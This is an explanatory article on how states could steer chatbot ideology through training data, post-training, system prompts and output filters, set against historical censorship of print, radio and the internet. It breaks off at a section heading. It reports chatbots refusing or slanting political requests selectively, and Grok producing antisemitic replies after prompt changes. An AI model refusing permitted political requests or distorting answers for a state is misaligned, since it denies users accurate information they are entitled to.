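# State control of the ideology of conversational AI, compared with print, broadcasting and the internet

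## What ideological control of a chatbot means and how a chatbot is built

Ideological control of conversational AI is a state's effort to shape what chatbots assert, omit, refuse and recommend on political matters. A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out written tasks in ordinary language. Two well-known examples are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name. States have tried to steer every earlier mass medium, usually through a point of control, which is a place in the medium's production or delivery where an official can inspect, block or change its content. Chatbots are now worth the same effort to states because people use them to find information. *Position* (2026), a paper by Ball and Hackemann on how censors could misuse AI safety methods, cites a Reuters survey of six countries in which weekly use of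 generative AI rose from 18% of respondents in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The most common purpose in the survey was looking for information.

Suppose someone wants to know what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters. A newspaper can publish an article written by a journalist and approved by an editor. The state can license the paper, read the copy before printing or seize the edition. A broadcaster sends one programme to everybody, and the state can withhold the frequency, appoint the director or jam a signal from abroad. A search engine returns a list of pages that other people wrote. The state can order the company to drop pages from the list, block the pages themselves or cut the internet connection, as Iran's authorities did in the longest nationwide shutdown recorded in Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026).

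A chatbot composes its answer after the question arrives, and a second person who words the question differently will get a different text. A state therefore has no printed edition to seize. Only the program exists beforehand, with tendencies to answer in one way or another. A state that wants a chatbot to give a particular account of 1989 has to influence the process that produces those tendencies, or intercept the answer before the user sees it.

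### The ideology of a model

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard definition of ideology as a set of beliefs about how society ought to be arranged and how to get there. It is hard to say whether a program has beliefs, but the study of censorship does not require an answer. A model's ideology here means the regular pattern in what it asserts, omits, refuses and recommends on contested political matters. A single odd reply does not establish such a pattern, but even accurate replies can be part of one. For example, a description of Tiananmen Square that covers its size and monuments but stops in 1988 leaves out the 1989 crackdown without stating anything false.

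Refusals show why the definition requires a pattern. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (July 2026) described a study by the Oversight Board of the technology company Meta. Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, agreed to make a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one critical of Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Each refusal alone could pass for general caution, and the political line appears only when the refusals are compared with the requests Claude accepted. The pattern does not prove that any of those governments imposed it, since a developer's own choices can protect a ruler who never demanded protection.

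Researchers at first measured the politics of models with questionnaires. Buyl and colleagues avoided them because answers to blunt opinion questions change with the wording and even the order of the options. They asked 19 models to describe each of 3,991 political figures, in every official United Nations language the model supported. In a fresh conversation, they then showed the same model its own description and asked how favourable the writer seemed to be towards the person. American models working in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. The two groups differed in both language and country of origin, so their effects cannot be separated in this comparison. The team also declined to call any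 model neutral. On this view, control means moving a model's pattern of judgements in a chosen direction, whether or not the model was neutral to begin with.

### What a state may want from a chatbot

The most familiar aim of ideological control is to suppress some answers. A model can openly refuse a request, or it can deflect by withholding help without saying so, for instance by pointing the user to official channels. It can also leave the matter out.

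Promoting some answers is a separate aim from suppressing others. Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship, which makes information inaccessible, from manipulation, which distorts a user's view of things, often without the user's knowledge. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) gives an example from Chinese services with DeepSeek built in, where the model supplies the official narrative when users search for certain topics. A user who gets an answer has less reason to look elsewhere than one who gets a blank page.

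A state may also want to learn what users think. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that authoritarian governments use information to monitor society, find failed policies and respond to grievances before they grow. They therefore have a reason to tolerate some criticism. This aim conflicts with suppression, because people who get nothing but refusals will probably stop bringing their complaints. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, list instruments that already serve surveillance, including city-wide face recognition and automatic removal of social-media posts. Those instruments are used to watch people from outside, whereas people explain their worries to a chatbot in full sentences.

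### From training text to stored conversation

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text. The network consists of many simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model behaves. Developers do not write its answers or opinions into it line by line.

In pretraining, developers gather a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, filter it, and train the network to predict it piece by piece, correcting the weights after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A state can remove some of this text or add its own. Waight and colleagues (2026) found that extra pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media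 made one model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable.

Pretraining produces a program that continues a text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample replies, then reward replies that human raters prefer or that follow written guidelines, and penalise the rest. The chatbot's manners, values and refusals largely take shape during this stage, called post-training. A state can try to dictate the sample replies, the guidelines or the list of things to refuse.

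When the model is deployed, the operator writes a **system prompt**, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation and usually hidden from the user. It may set a tone or a role, or forbid a subject. An operator can rewrite it in minutes because doing so doesn't require changing the model's weights.

An **output filter** is separate software that checks the user's prompt or the model's reply and blocks or replaces text that contains listed words or that a trained classifier labels as forbidden. Ball and Hackemann report that Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. They presume that a filter was responsible.

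Operators can store what users type and what the chatbot replies, and developers use feedback from real conversations to correct later versions. An official with access to these records can see which questions people ask and, where accounts carry real names, who asked them.

Only pretraining and post-training change the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, filters and web access. This matters to a censor because someone who downloads a model runs it without the operator's system prompt and filter. For *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu compared the two situations in 2024 using Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On Hugging Face, an international site for sharing models, Qwen defended the right to mock national leaders. On a Chinese platform, its answer depended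 on the type of regime. Yu also saw Qwen reverse itself when asked the same question twice, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence of a difference between the platforms.

Ball and Hackemann rate the stages by what it takes to misuse them. The ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements.

| | Pretraining text | Post-training | System prompt and output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
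| Access required | The pretraining process | The model's weights | The running service |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

A state thus needs more resources to make a deeper change. Ball and Hackemann note that further training can remove even the "persistent" effects of post-training. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which stage is responsible for an omission. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, lists the training text, later fine-tuning and after-the-fact filtering as possible causes of the same omission.

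### Four questions for comparing the levers

To set these levers beside the older kinds of censorship, one can put the same four questions to each.

State control of a chatbot governs how it tends to answer a whole family of requests, whereas a book censor rules on a work, a broadcasting authority on a channel, and a social-media moderator on a post. Liu and colleagues observe that the restriction has to work for every prompt and every phrasing, while a platform deals with a fixed stock of posts. It also affects drafting, translating and organising, tasks that platform moderation never covered. In their experiments, Chinese-developed models refused political requests more often when the request concerned China than when the identical request concerned a foreign or imaginary country. Changing only the place name could therefore change the response, even though no particular text was banned.

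Control can act before or after publication. Lawyers call control before publication, such as a licence or an approval test, prior restraint. Post-training acts before a chatbot's answer exists, a filter acts within seconds of the answer being written, and a fine comes later. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot because each reply is a new publication to one reader, and an official who approves a model does so before anyone has seen the replies it will write.

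Either an official or a private company that fears officials may carry out ideological control. Liu and colleagues describe model developers as a new type of intermediary, which must turn a vague legal phrase into working rules. Such companies may well block too much. If the law punishes them for letting forbidden speech through but never for blocking permitted speech, a broad refusal is safer for them than a precise one. Legal scholars call it collateral censorship when a private intermediary that is liable for other people's speech removes too much of it.

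Forbidden content is harder for the state to notice in a chatbot than in print. Police can find a forbidden article on a news-stand, but a forbidden reply appears on one screen, and the state learns of it only by testing the chatbot, reading stored conversations or waiting for someone to pass on a screenshot. Censorship is also harder for the public to notice. Researchers can find and count deleted posts, as Liu and colleagues point out, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it, and even that user may not notice an omission.

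### Two opposing expectations

Some observers expect control to fail because no censor can foresee how a model will generalise, that is, apply patterns from its training material to cases the material did not contain. In 2023, in remarks that Democracy Digest reprinted, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explained that even someone who learns from "a censored set of books" may combine what is in them into something politically sensitive.

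Berg (2026), in the Wall Street Journal essay *AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism*, takes the argument much further. Berg reasons that a model that predicts human writing well must also learn the habits of argument in it, namely consistency, weighing evidence and free inquiry. Earlier censorship worked at chokepoints such as websites and search results, but a conversation with a chatbot is private and can follow one person's thinking wherever it leads. A chatbot can also reply to its users, which Radio Free Europe could not do with its listeners. Berg predicts that a state that trains its models to give wrong answers on forbidden subjects will end up with worse models.

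Elon Musk's trouble with Grok, his company's chatbot, supports the part of Berg's argument about unpredictability. Ball and Hackemann report that Grok produced antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler after changes to its system prompt, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect". This is evidence that a controller can miss his target, but hardly evidence that models drift towards free inquiry. Berg's argument also needs that second claim, which has less support. In Yu's small comparison, DeepSeek gave pro-party answers both on its own website and on Hugging Face, so leaving the company's service did not produce liberal answers. The predicted loss of quality is also doubtful, since Chinese models released in 2025 regularly reached top benchmark scores, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a publication of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency.

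The economist Tyler Cowen makes a more modest claim in *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). He argues that Chinese developers may censor a few questions about Chinese politics, but that their models' answers on everything else still reflect Western ways of thinking. This could be true even of a model that never makes a forbidden statement about Taiwan.

Others expect states to be able to control chatbots, partly because few companies supply them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Ball and Hackemann count only a handful of dominant companies, mostly in the United States and China. A state that can command those companies does not have to police millions of writers, because one change to a model alters the answers all its users get. Ball and Hackemann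 add that a company might apply the strictest government's rules everywhere to save the expense of separate versions, but they show no chatbot maker doing so. Another reason is the precedent of the internet, which many Westerners once thought uncontrollable. In a passage that Democracy Digest quoted in 2023, The Economist called it naive to think that the Chinese Communist Party could not do with AI what it had done with the web.

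This view depends on the number of suppliers staying small. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and developers can also train a new model cheaply on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples, though they still had to start with a capable model.

The two expectations can both hold, because a state can command a small number of developers more easily even if unforeseen generalisation makes it harder for those developers to control their models. Both effects were visible in February 2023 with ChatYuan, which Berg describes as China's first ChatGPT-style chatbot. It called Russia's invasion of Ukraine "a war of aggression", an answer its makers had failed to prevent, and the service was offline within 72 hours of its launch.

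## How states controlled print, broadcasting and the internet

People who expect states to fail to control chatbots and people who expect them to succeed both cite earlier media, and the record partly supports each side. States seldom kept forbidden material out of a country entirely. Usually they made it expensive, slow or dangerous to obtain, or distracted people with other material. This often worked, because most people would not go to much trouble to get what was forbidden.

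### Printing presses and licences

A printing press was heavy, needed trained workers and used a great deal of paper, so a government could hope to know where every press stood. In England, Queen Mary and her husband, Philip of Spain, gave the Stationers' Company, a London guild with 97 full members, a monopoly on printing in 1557, with a few exceptions such as the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. UWM Libraries' *Expiration of the Licensing Act* describes the monopoly as a remedy against "seditious and heretical books". It left the guild's members with little competition and gave them their own reasons to hunt down illegal printers, which helped the Crown.

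Parliament renewed the arrangement in the Licensing Act of 1662, soon after Charles II regained the throne. The king could already ban particular books and arrest their printers. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) explains that his government also wanted control before publication, and that a minister told the House of Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the recent civil war. The Act required printers to get a licence for each book before printing it. It also banned any doctrine contrary to the Christian faith or to the teachings of the Church of England, according to the text quoted in Free Speech History's *1662*. Royal messengers and the heads of the guild could search for illegal work with a warrant, but they needed a special one to search a nobleman's house.

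Roger L'Estrange, who as Surveyor of the Press licensed books outside reserved subjects such as law and divinity, suspected that the guild's printers and booksellers were undermining the rules they were supposed to enforce. Any state that hands censorship to an industry can have the same problem, since the industry earns its money by publishing.

The Act lapsed in 1679, returned in 1685 and expired for good in 1695. Its final expiry had little to do with free speech. The philosopher John Locke complained to Edward Clarke, a friend in the Commons, about the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", whose monopoly led to badly printed classics at excessive prices. Deazley shows that the Commons gave much the same commercial reasons for letting the Act expire. Its committee added that the Act had not achieved its purpose and that the ordinary courts could punish treasonable books without it.

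After the Licensing Act lapsed, the government relied mainly on the law of seditious libel, according to the Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005). This law made it a crime to publish matter likely to stir up feeling against the authorities, and Daniel Defoe was among those prosecuted under it. Printers set up in provincial towns such as Birmingham and Chester. According to Cannon's *Licensing Act*, newspapers had established themselves in London and the provinces within a decade, though Parliament kept its own debates out of print until the 1770s. Printers no longer needed permission to publish, but they could be punished afterwards. The growth of newspapers suggests that this change mattered, although fierce party rivalry probably helped them grow too.

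The Catholic Church attempted wider control, with a list of forbidden books for readers in every country. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman *Index of Prohibited Books* in 1559, and the Church abandoned the list only in 1966. Catholics needed permission to read a listed book, but the censors allowed some works once their owners had altered certain passages. In 1616 they suspended Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth until it was corrected, and in 1620 they published the corrections for owners to make by hand. The historian Owen Gingerich tracked down hundreds of surviving copies for *The Book Nobody Read* (2004) and found the corrections in most of those that had been in Italy, but in hardly any from other countries. The Index was effective only where local authorities and readers cooperated, and printers in Protestant cities such as Geneva and Amsterdam could sell books that Rome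 had banned.

The Soviet Union came closer to complete control of print, because the state owned the presses, the publishers and the bookshops. From 1922 the agency Glavlit checked texts before publication against a secret list of forbidden subjects, and no printer could run a job without its approval. Forbidden texts still spread as samizdat, from the Russian for "self-publishing". People typed them out with carbon paper and passed the copies to friends, some of whom typed them out again. The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a bulletin on political arrests and trials, circulated this way from 1968 until the early 1980s.

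People copied samizdat on typewriters instead of printing presses. A typist could make only a handful of legible copies at a time, and anyone who passed them on risked prison. Samizdat readers were mostly educated people in the big cities. Other people could still get the forbidden texts, but they needed the right friends, had to spend some nights typing and risked arrest.

### Transmitters, licences and jamming

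Radio stations that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so someone has to allocate frequencies. This gave governments a technical reason for licensing that had never existed for print. Powerful transmitters were also expensive and hard to hide. Many European states reserved broadcasting for a single public or state body. In Britain, the BBC had no legal domestic competitor in television until 1955 or in radio until 1973. The United States licensed private stations instead, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that the scarcity of frequencies allowed the government to make a station give airtime to a person it had attacked. Five years later, the court rejected a similar duty for newspapers.

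Political control of German radio changed so abruptly that economists could measure the effect on voting. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, by Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), covers three periods. Before 1929, stations largely avoided politics. From 1929, the governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, broadcast political programmes in their own favour and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. The Nazis gained control of radio after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election. The economists calculated how well each of 958 districts could receive the signal, based on the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. They then compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with good and poor reception over five parliamentary elections.

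Radio reduced the Nazi vote while democratic governments controlled it. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. By March 1933, under Hitler's government, radio was helping the Nazis, who would have won 41.0% instead of 43.9% if it had gone silent that January. A gain of 2.9 points was large for five weeks, especially as the campaign was aimed at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio, but the Nazis would have been by far the largest party without it. Hitler's government took over radio easily because the previous government had already centralised it, placing the regional stations under the Interior Ministry in late 1932.

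The Nazis fully controlled the radio transmitters, but their broadcasts had opposite effects in different places. In places with a long history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by pogroms in 1348–1350, exposure to Nazi radio increased the number of antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and the number of Jews deported before 1942, mostly after denunciations by other Germans. In places where antisemitism had historically been low, exposure reduced both. Adena and colleagues conclude that the broadcasts worked at least partly by persuasion. If the broadcasts had only let people know that attacks on Jews would go unpunished, deportations and letters should not have fallen anywhere.

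In Rwanda, Hutu extremists with close ties to the government founded the radio station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993. During the genocide of 1994, its presenters called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used the fact that Rwanda's hills block radio waves, so one village can have reception while its neighbour has none. The study compared 1,065 villages with others in the same local area, allowing for altitude and distance from the transmitters. It measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for it.

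An increase of one standard deviation in coverage, or roughly 23 percentage points of a village's area, was associated with 12–13% more participants. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, some 10% of the total, to the station. Another national station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect. Among the militias, reception in neighbouring villages accounted for about 16,000 additional participants, and reception in their own village for only 6,000. A small number of listeners probably went out and recruited others face to face.

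Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that people who could receive the station did not necessarily listen to it, and the study had no data on who tuned in. The median village had a signal in only a tenth of its area. The German team could check signal strength against radio subscriptions. Danning also found that adding reception to the Rwandan model did not help it predict the violence in villages left out of the calculation. This does not refute the study, because a real effect can be too small to improve predictions, but the study's estimate of 10% is much less certain than the German figures.

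Licensing could not control stations in other countries, whose short-wave signals could travel thousands of kilometres by bouncing off the upper atmosphere. Nazi Germany prosecuted people who listened to foreign stations, and local party "wireless wardens" reported them. The Soviet Union preferred jamming, which meant transmitting noise on the foreign station's frequency. It jammed American, British and other broadcasts, with some long pauses, from the late 1940s until 1988. A local jammer could drown out a signal in a city but not across the countryside, and foreign broadcasters responded by repeating programmes on several frequencies. Patient Soviet listeners could usually hear something, though the state spent heavily to make listening difficult.

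Evidence is mixed on whether foreign broadcasts influenced the people they reached. Danning lists studies that link better BBC reception to more resistance activity in wartime Italy, and better reception of Serbian radio to more support for extreme nationalists in Croatian villages. Danning also lists a study that found no association between access to West German television and protests in East Germany.

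### The internet and its liable companies

Online, a person can publish without a printing press or a broadcast frequency, and no ministry could license every speaker. In *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), the legal scholar Jack Balkin described how states adapted. Old-school regulation acts on speakers and publishers through arrests, fines, court orders and the seizure of copies. New-school regulation acts on the companies that carry speech, such as internet providers, search engines and payment services, which the state pressures or persuades to block and monitor speech on its behalf. An official who can order a company to remove a post does not need to know who wrote it. States still use the old methods too, including imprisoning bloggers.

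China's best-known instrument is the Great Firewall, a set of filters on the country's international connections that blocks listed foreign sites. A virtual private network (VPN) gets round it by sending traffic through an encrypted link to a computer abroad. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) points out that blocking foreign sites does little to stop Chinese people from talking to one another, because domestic services replace them. Keyword filters on those services reject posts that contain banned words. Users get round the filters with words that look or sound similar, such as "river crab" for "harmonious", from the official slogan "harmonious society".

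Deletion by human readers is harder to evade. When King and colleagues did their research, a single site might employ up to 1,000 censors, and the authorities could fine or close a company that failed to comply. In three cases the team timed, censors made most deletions within 24 hours. They did not hide the deletions, and a deleted page often carried a notice, sometimes with two cartoon police officers.

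This kind of delegation encourages collateral censorship. A website earns almost nothing from any one post, so it has less reason to take a risk than the author, who may care about the message. Vague rules make the problem worse because more posts look like they might break them.

For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) set up their own social media site inside China, closed to the public, to see the censorship system from a company's side. The software came with censorship switched off, but the operator could set it to hold posts for review based on keyword, user, internet address or forum. The supplier's support staff advised on satisfying the government and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. Interviews with people in the business revealed a great deal of uncertainty about what the government required. King and colleagues suggest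 that officials may sometimes find this uncertainty useful, since people are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden.

Government-run sites held the largest share of posts for review before publication, and private sites held the smallest. The team's explanation is that a government employee could lose their job over one mistake, while private sites needed posts to attract users and the authorities rarely shut them down.

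### What Chinese censors removed

King and colleagues examined whether Chinese censors were targeting criticism of the government, as many scholars had assumed, or collective-action potential. A post had this potential if it was linked to people gathering or organising outside official control, whether for or against the government. The researchers used programs to download 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese sites in the first half of 2011, before the censors reached them, and later checked which had disappeared. About 13% of the posts had.

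King and colleagues found 87 bursts of online discussion and traced each to an event. During bursts about protests, or about people who had organised protests before, the share of deleted posts averaged 27 percentage points higher than at other times in the same topic. It was 1 point lower during bursts about government policy and 4 points lower during those about other news. The team then separated supportive posts from critical ones. Censors deleted about 80% of each kind around three collective-action events, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, and about 10% of each kind on three policy subjects, such as the one-child policy.

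Chinese censors left up a post that accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of democracy and mentioned Tiananmen, but deleted one that condemned a bomber in the city of Fuzhou and praised the government's housing policy. They also removed posts spreading a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation. The rumour was not political, but it had sent crowds to the shops after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan. Pornography and criticism of the censors did not fit the pattern, because the censors removed both at a high rate all the time.

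The 2011 data could not include posts that sites had blocked before publication, so the team ran an experiment in 2013. They wrote 1,200 posts about current events and submitted them to 100 sites, randomly assigning which account submitted which kind of post. Posts about collective-action events were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events, depending on the event. Whether a post praised or criticized the government made no clear difference.

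The experiment also revealed a much cruder form of control, automatic keyword filtering. Of the 100 sites, 66 automatically held at least some posts for review before publication. They held 40% of everything the team submitted, and 63% of those posts never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions were blocked. The keyword lists caught slightly more posts for the government than against it, because supporters and critics use the same political words. King and colleagues found that human censors, rather than the filters, made the system selective.

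*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the collective-action account of Chinese censorship with that of Tai (2014), who argues that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because Tai's claim concerns news, while King and colleagues studied posts by members of the public, and a government can fear criticism from newspapers more than criticism from bloggers. King and colleagues' evidence comes from 2011 and 2013, and they later cautioned that censorship practice varied by platform and place and kept changing. Their finding is still the most precise description of what the censors targeted, and Liu and colleagues have since tested it on chatbots.

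### Fear, friction and flooding

*Censored* (2018), by Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote these studies, sorts methods of censorship by how they affect the public. Fear of punishment keeps people from speaking or reading. Friction makes information harder or more expensive to reach, for example through a slow connection, a search result buried on a late page or having to pay for a VPN. Flooding surrounds unwanted information with so much other material that fewer people notice it.

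Fear works only on people who know about the threat, so a government that threatens everyone also tells everyone what it wants to hide. Roberts argues that the Chinese authorities therefore use fear mainly against journalists, activists and others with an audience, and rely on friction and flooding for the rest of the population. Ordinary users may not recognise either as censorship; for example, a page that fails to load could be a network fault.

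The best evidence on flooding comes from two years of emails that an anonymous blogger leaked in 2014 from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district with fewer than half a million people. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted from the emails 43,757 posts that commentators had written for the government while posing as ordinary citizens. Chinese internet users call such commentators the "50-cent party", after a false rumour that they were paid 50 cents per post.

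The Chinese government's online commentators hardly ever argued with its critics, although journalists and most academics had believed that they did. Most of their posts cheered for China, its revolutionary history or other patriotic symbols, and the posts came in coordinated bursts. King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to change the subject, above all when discussion might lead to collective action. They estimate that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year, but they extrapolated from one district to the whole country, so the number is best taken as a guide to scale. The evidence on what the posts said is firmer, because the team could read them directly.

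### When people can get past the censor

If censorship works mainly through friction and flooding, removing a technical barrier should change less than one might expect. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, which reports an experiment with university students in Beijing from 2015 to 2017. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary, gives the number of students as 1,400, while Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gave 1,800 for an earlier version of the paper. Chen and Yang randomly assigned students either to keep their usual censored internet or to receive free access to the uncensored internet. They also encouraged some of those with access to read foreign news.

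Free access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information, but encouragement did. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, some students could earn US$2.50 per quiz by looking things up in the Chinese edition of The New York Times. The quizzes stopped after four months, but these students continued to spend 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students who had only received access. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying US$4.50 a month themselves to keep the connection.

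Even 3.4 minutes of reading a week changed what the students thought. Access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across the measured outcomes, according to Lantern. The American Economic Association reports that the students grew more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on leaving China. They passed relatively little of what they learned to others. Chen and Yang put these results into a simple model and concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens gained open access.

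Students at Beijing universities initially had little interest in foreign news, though they might be expected to be among the people most curious about it. A few dollars and four months were enough to change this. Low demand may be partly a product of censorship, because people who have never read a source have little idea what it offers.

Suddenly censoring something people already use can leave them with access to more information. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, examines the Chinese government's block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. They compared the activity of users whose posts carried a location in mainland China before and after the block, and also looked at app downloads and visits to censored websites.

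After China blocked Instagram, about half of its users there stopped using it. Many of the others got VPNs, and one VPN app rose overnight from below 1,000th place in China's download rankings to the top ten. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that millions of people acquired VPNs because of the block. Since a VPN gives access to every blocked site, people who had wanted only to share photographs also joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and followed Chinese activists.

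The students in Beijing could get past the firewall but were not in the habit of using the sites it blocked. Instagram's users were already used to the service, so they looked for a way around the block. Censorship therefore works best when a state introduces it early and gradually, before people depend on a source. Even among Instagram's users, who had lost a service they used and liked, about half gave up.

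### The three media compared

A government can block access completely, as Iran did when it shut down the internet, but it then also cuts off its own shops and banks. In ordinary times, some people always got through. Samizdat readers, short-wave listeners and VPN users all had to spend money, make an effort or take a risk, and states could tolerate them as long as they were few and did not organise. Likewise, one user who gets a Chinese model to give a forbidden answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests does not show that control has failed, just as one typed copy of a banned novel did not show that Soviet censorship had failed. A fair test of control over chatbots should consider how many people try to get such answers and what everyone else reads instead.

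The table puts the four questions about earlier forms of control to each medium.

| | Print | Broadcasting | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the state control? | The individual work and the right to own a press | The frequency, the station and its staff | The website, the post and the search result |
| Before or after publication? | Before, under licensing; after, under seditious libel | Before, through licences and appointments; during transmission, through jamming | Before, through blocking and review; after, through deletion, often within a day |
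| Who carries it out? | Officials, in England with a privileged guild | A state broadcaster or licensed companies | Mostly private companies that fear punishment |
| How easy is it to notice? | Police can find forbidden copies; readers may never learn of a rejected manuscript | Anyone can hear a station or a jammer; listening at home is hard to detect | Companies can search posts; users may see a deletion but often miss friction |
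| Usual leak | Foreign printing, smuggling and hand copying | Short-wave stations abroad | VPNs and coded language |

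## Control through training data

Censoring a newspaper keeps text from its readers directly, whereas altering a chatbot's training data affects users indirectly, through the answers a model later produces from it. A state can alter this data by censoring the web pages that developers copy, publishing large amounts of its own text, or regulating what developers may collect.

### How common phrases become likely answers

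Each wrong prediction in pretraining changes the weights only slightly, so a phrase that appears once has almost no effect. If hundreds of newspapers print it, the changes add up, and the model becomes likely to produce the phrase when it continues a similar passage. Suppose that nine out of ten Chinese texts that ask whether China is a democracy go on to say yes. A model trained on them will usually say yes too, even though nobody instructed it to.

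The language of a question affects a model's answer because models process text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often words or parts of words, and languages such as Chinese and English have few tokens in common. A model therefore draws more on patterns from text in the language of the question, though some of what it learns in one language carries over to others. This favours a state whose language few people speak abroad, because most of the text in that language comes from places it governs. A British government could not control English training data in the same way, because most English text comes from outside Britain.

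### What censorship removes

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), published the year before ChatGPT appeared, Yang and Roberts measured what a program learns from censored text. They compared two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. China has blocked all of Chinese Wikipedia since May 2015, and most people there use Baidu Baike, which belongs to the search company Baidu and was 16 times larger than Chinese Wikipedia in 2019. Baidu Baike's editors must register under their real names, reviewers check every edit before publication, and pages on subjects such as national leaders may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the site returned an error.

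Blocking a site also reduces how much uncensored material people write for it. After an earlier block of Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, even contributors outside mainland China wrote less for it, apparently because they had lost much of their audience.

Yang and Roberts examined word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words so that those used in similar contexts lie close together. Other researchers had used the same method to produce one set from Baidu Baike and another from Wikipedia. In the Baidu Baike set, words for democracy lay closer to words such as "chaos" and further from words such as "stability" than they did in the Wikipedia set, a difference of half a standard deviation. Words for the Communist Party shifted the other way by a full standard deviation. The names of dissidents showed no consistent shift, probably because censorship had left too little about them in Baidu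 Baike to create any association. As Yang and Roberts acknowledge, the two encyclopedias differ in more than censorship, so censorship may not account for all of the difference.

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) looked for similar effects in seven Western models. The researchers compared the models' answers in simplified characters, used in mainland China, with their answers in traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts but be encoded differently, so the comparison avoids most of the problems of translation. The prompts for each model covered 582 keywords that Chinese platforms censor, 500 detained dissidents and 65 other sensitive subjects, with 491 harmless nouns as a control. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, it described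 farming, music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. In traditional characters, it described camps, surveillance and genocide.

The overall results were more mixed than that example. Every model showed a difference between simplified and traditional characters on at least one of four measures. One measure was a classifier that the team trained to recognise censored text. It rated simplified answers as more censored than traditional ones for GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2. But Llama also showed a difference for harmless nouns, which censorship would not explain. For the two Claude models, the classifier labelled many traditional answers as censored and almost no simplified ones. Taken together, the models also refused more questions in traditional characters than in simplified ones. The team counted a difference in either direction as possible evidence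 of censorship bias, which makes refusals a weak measure of it.

### What state media add

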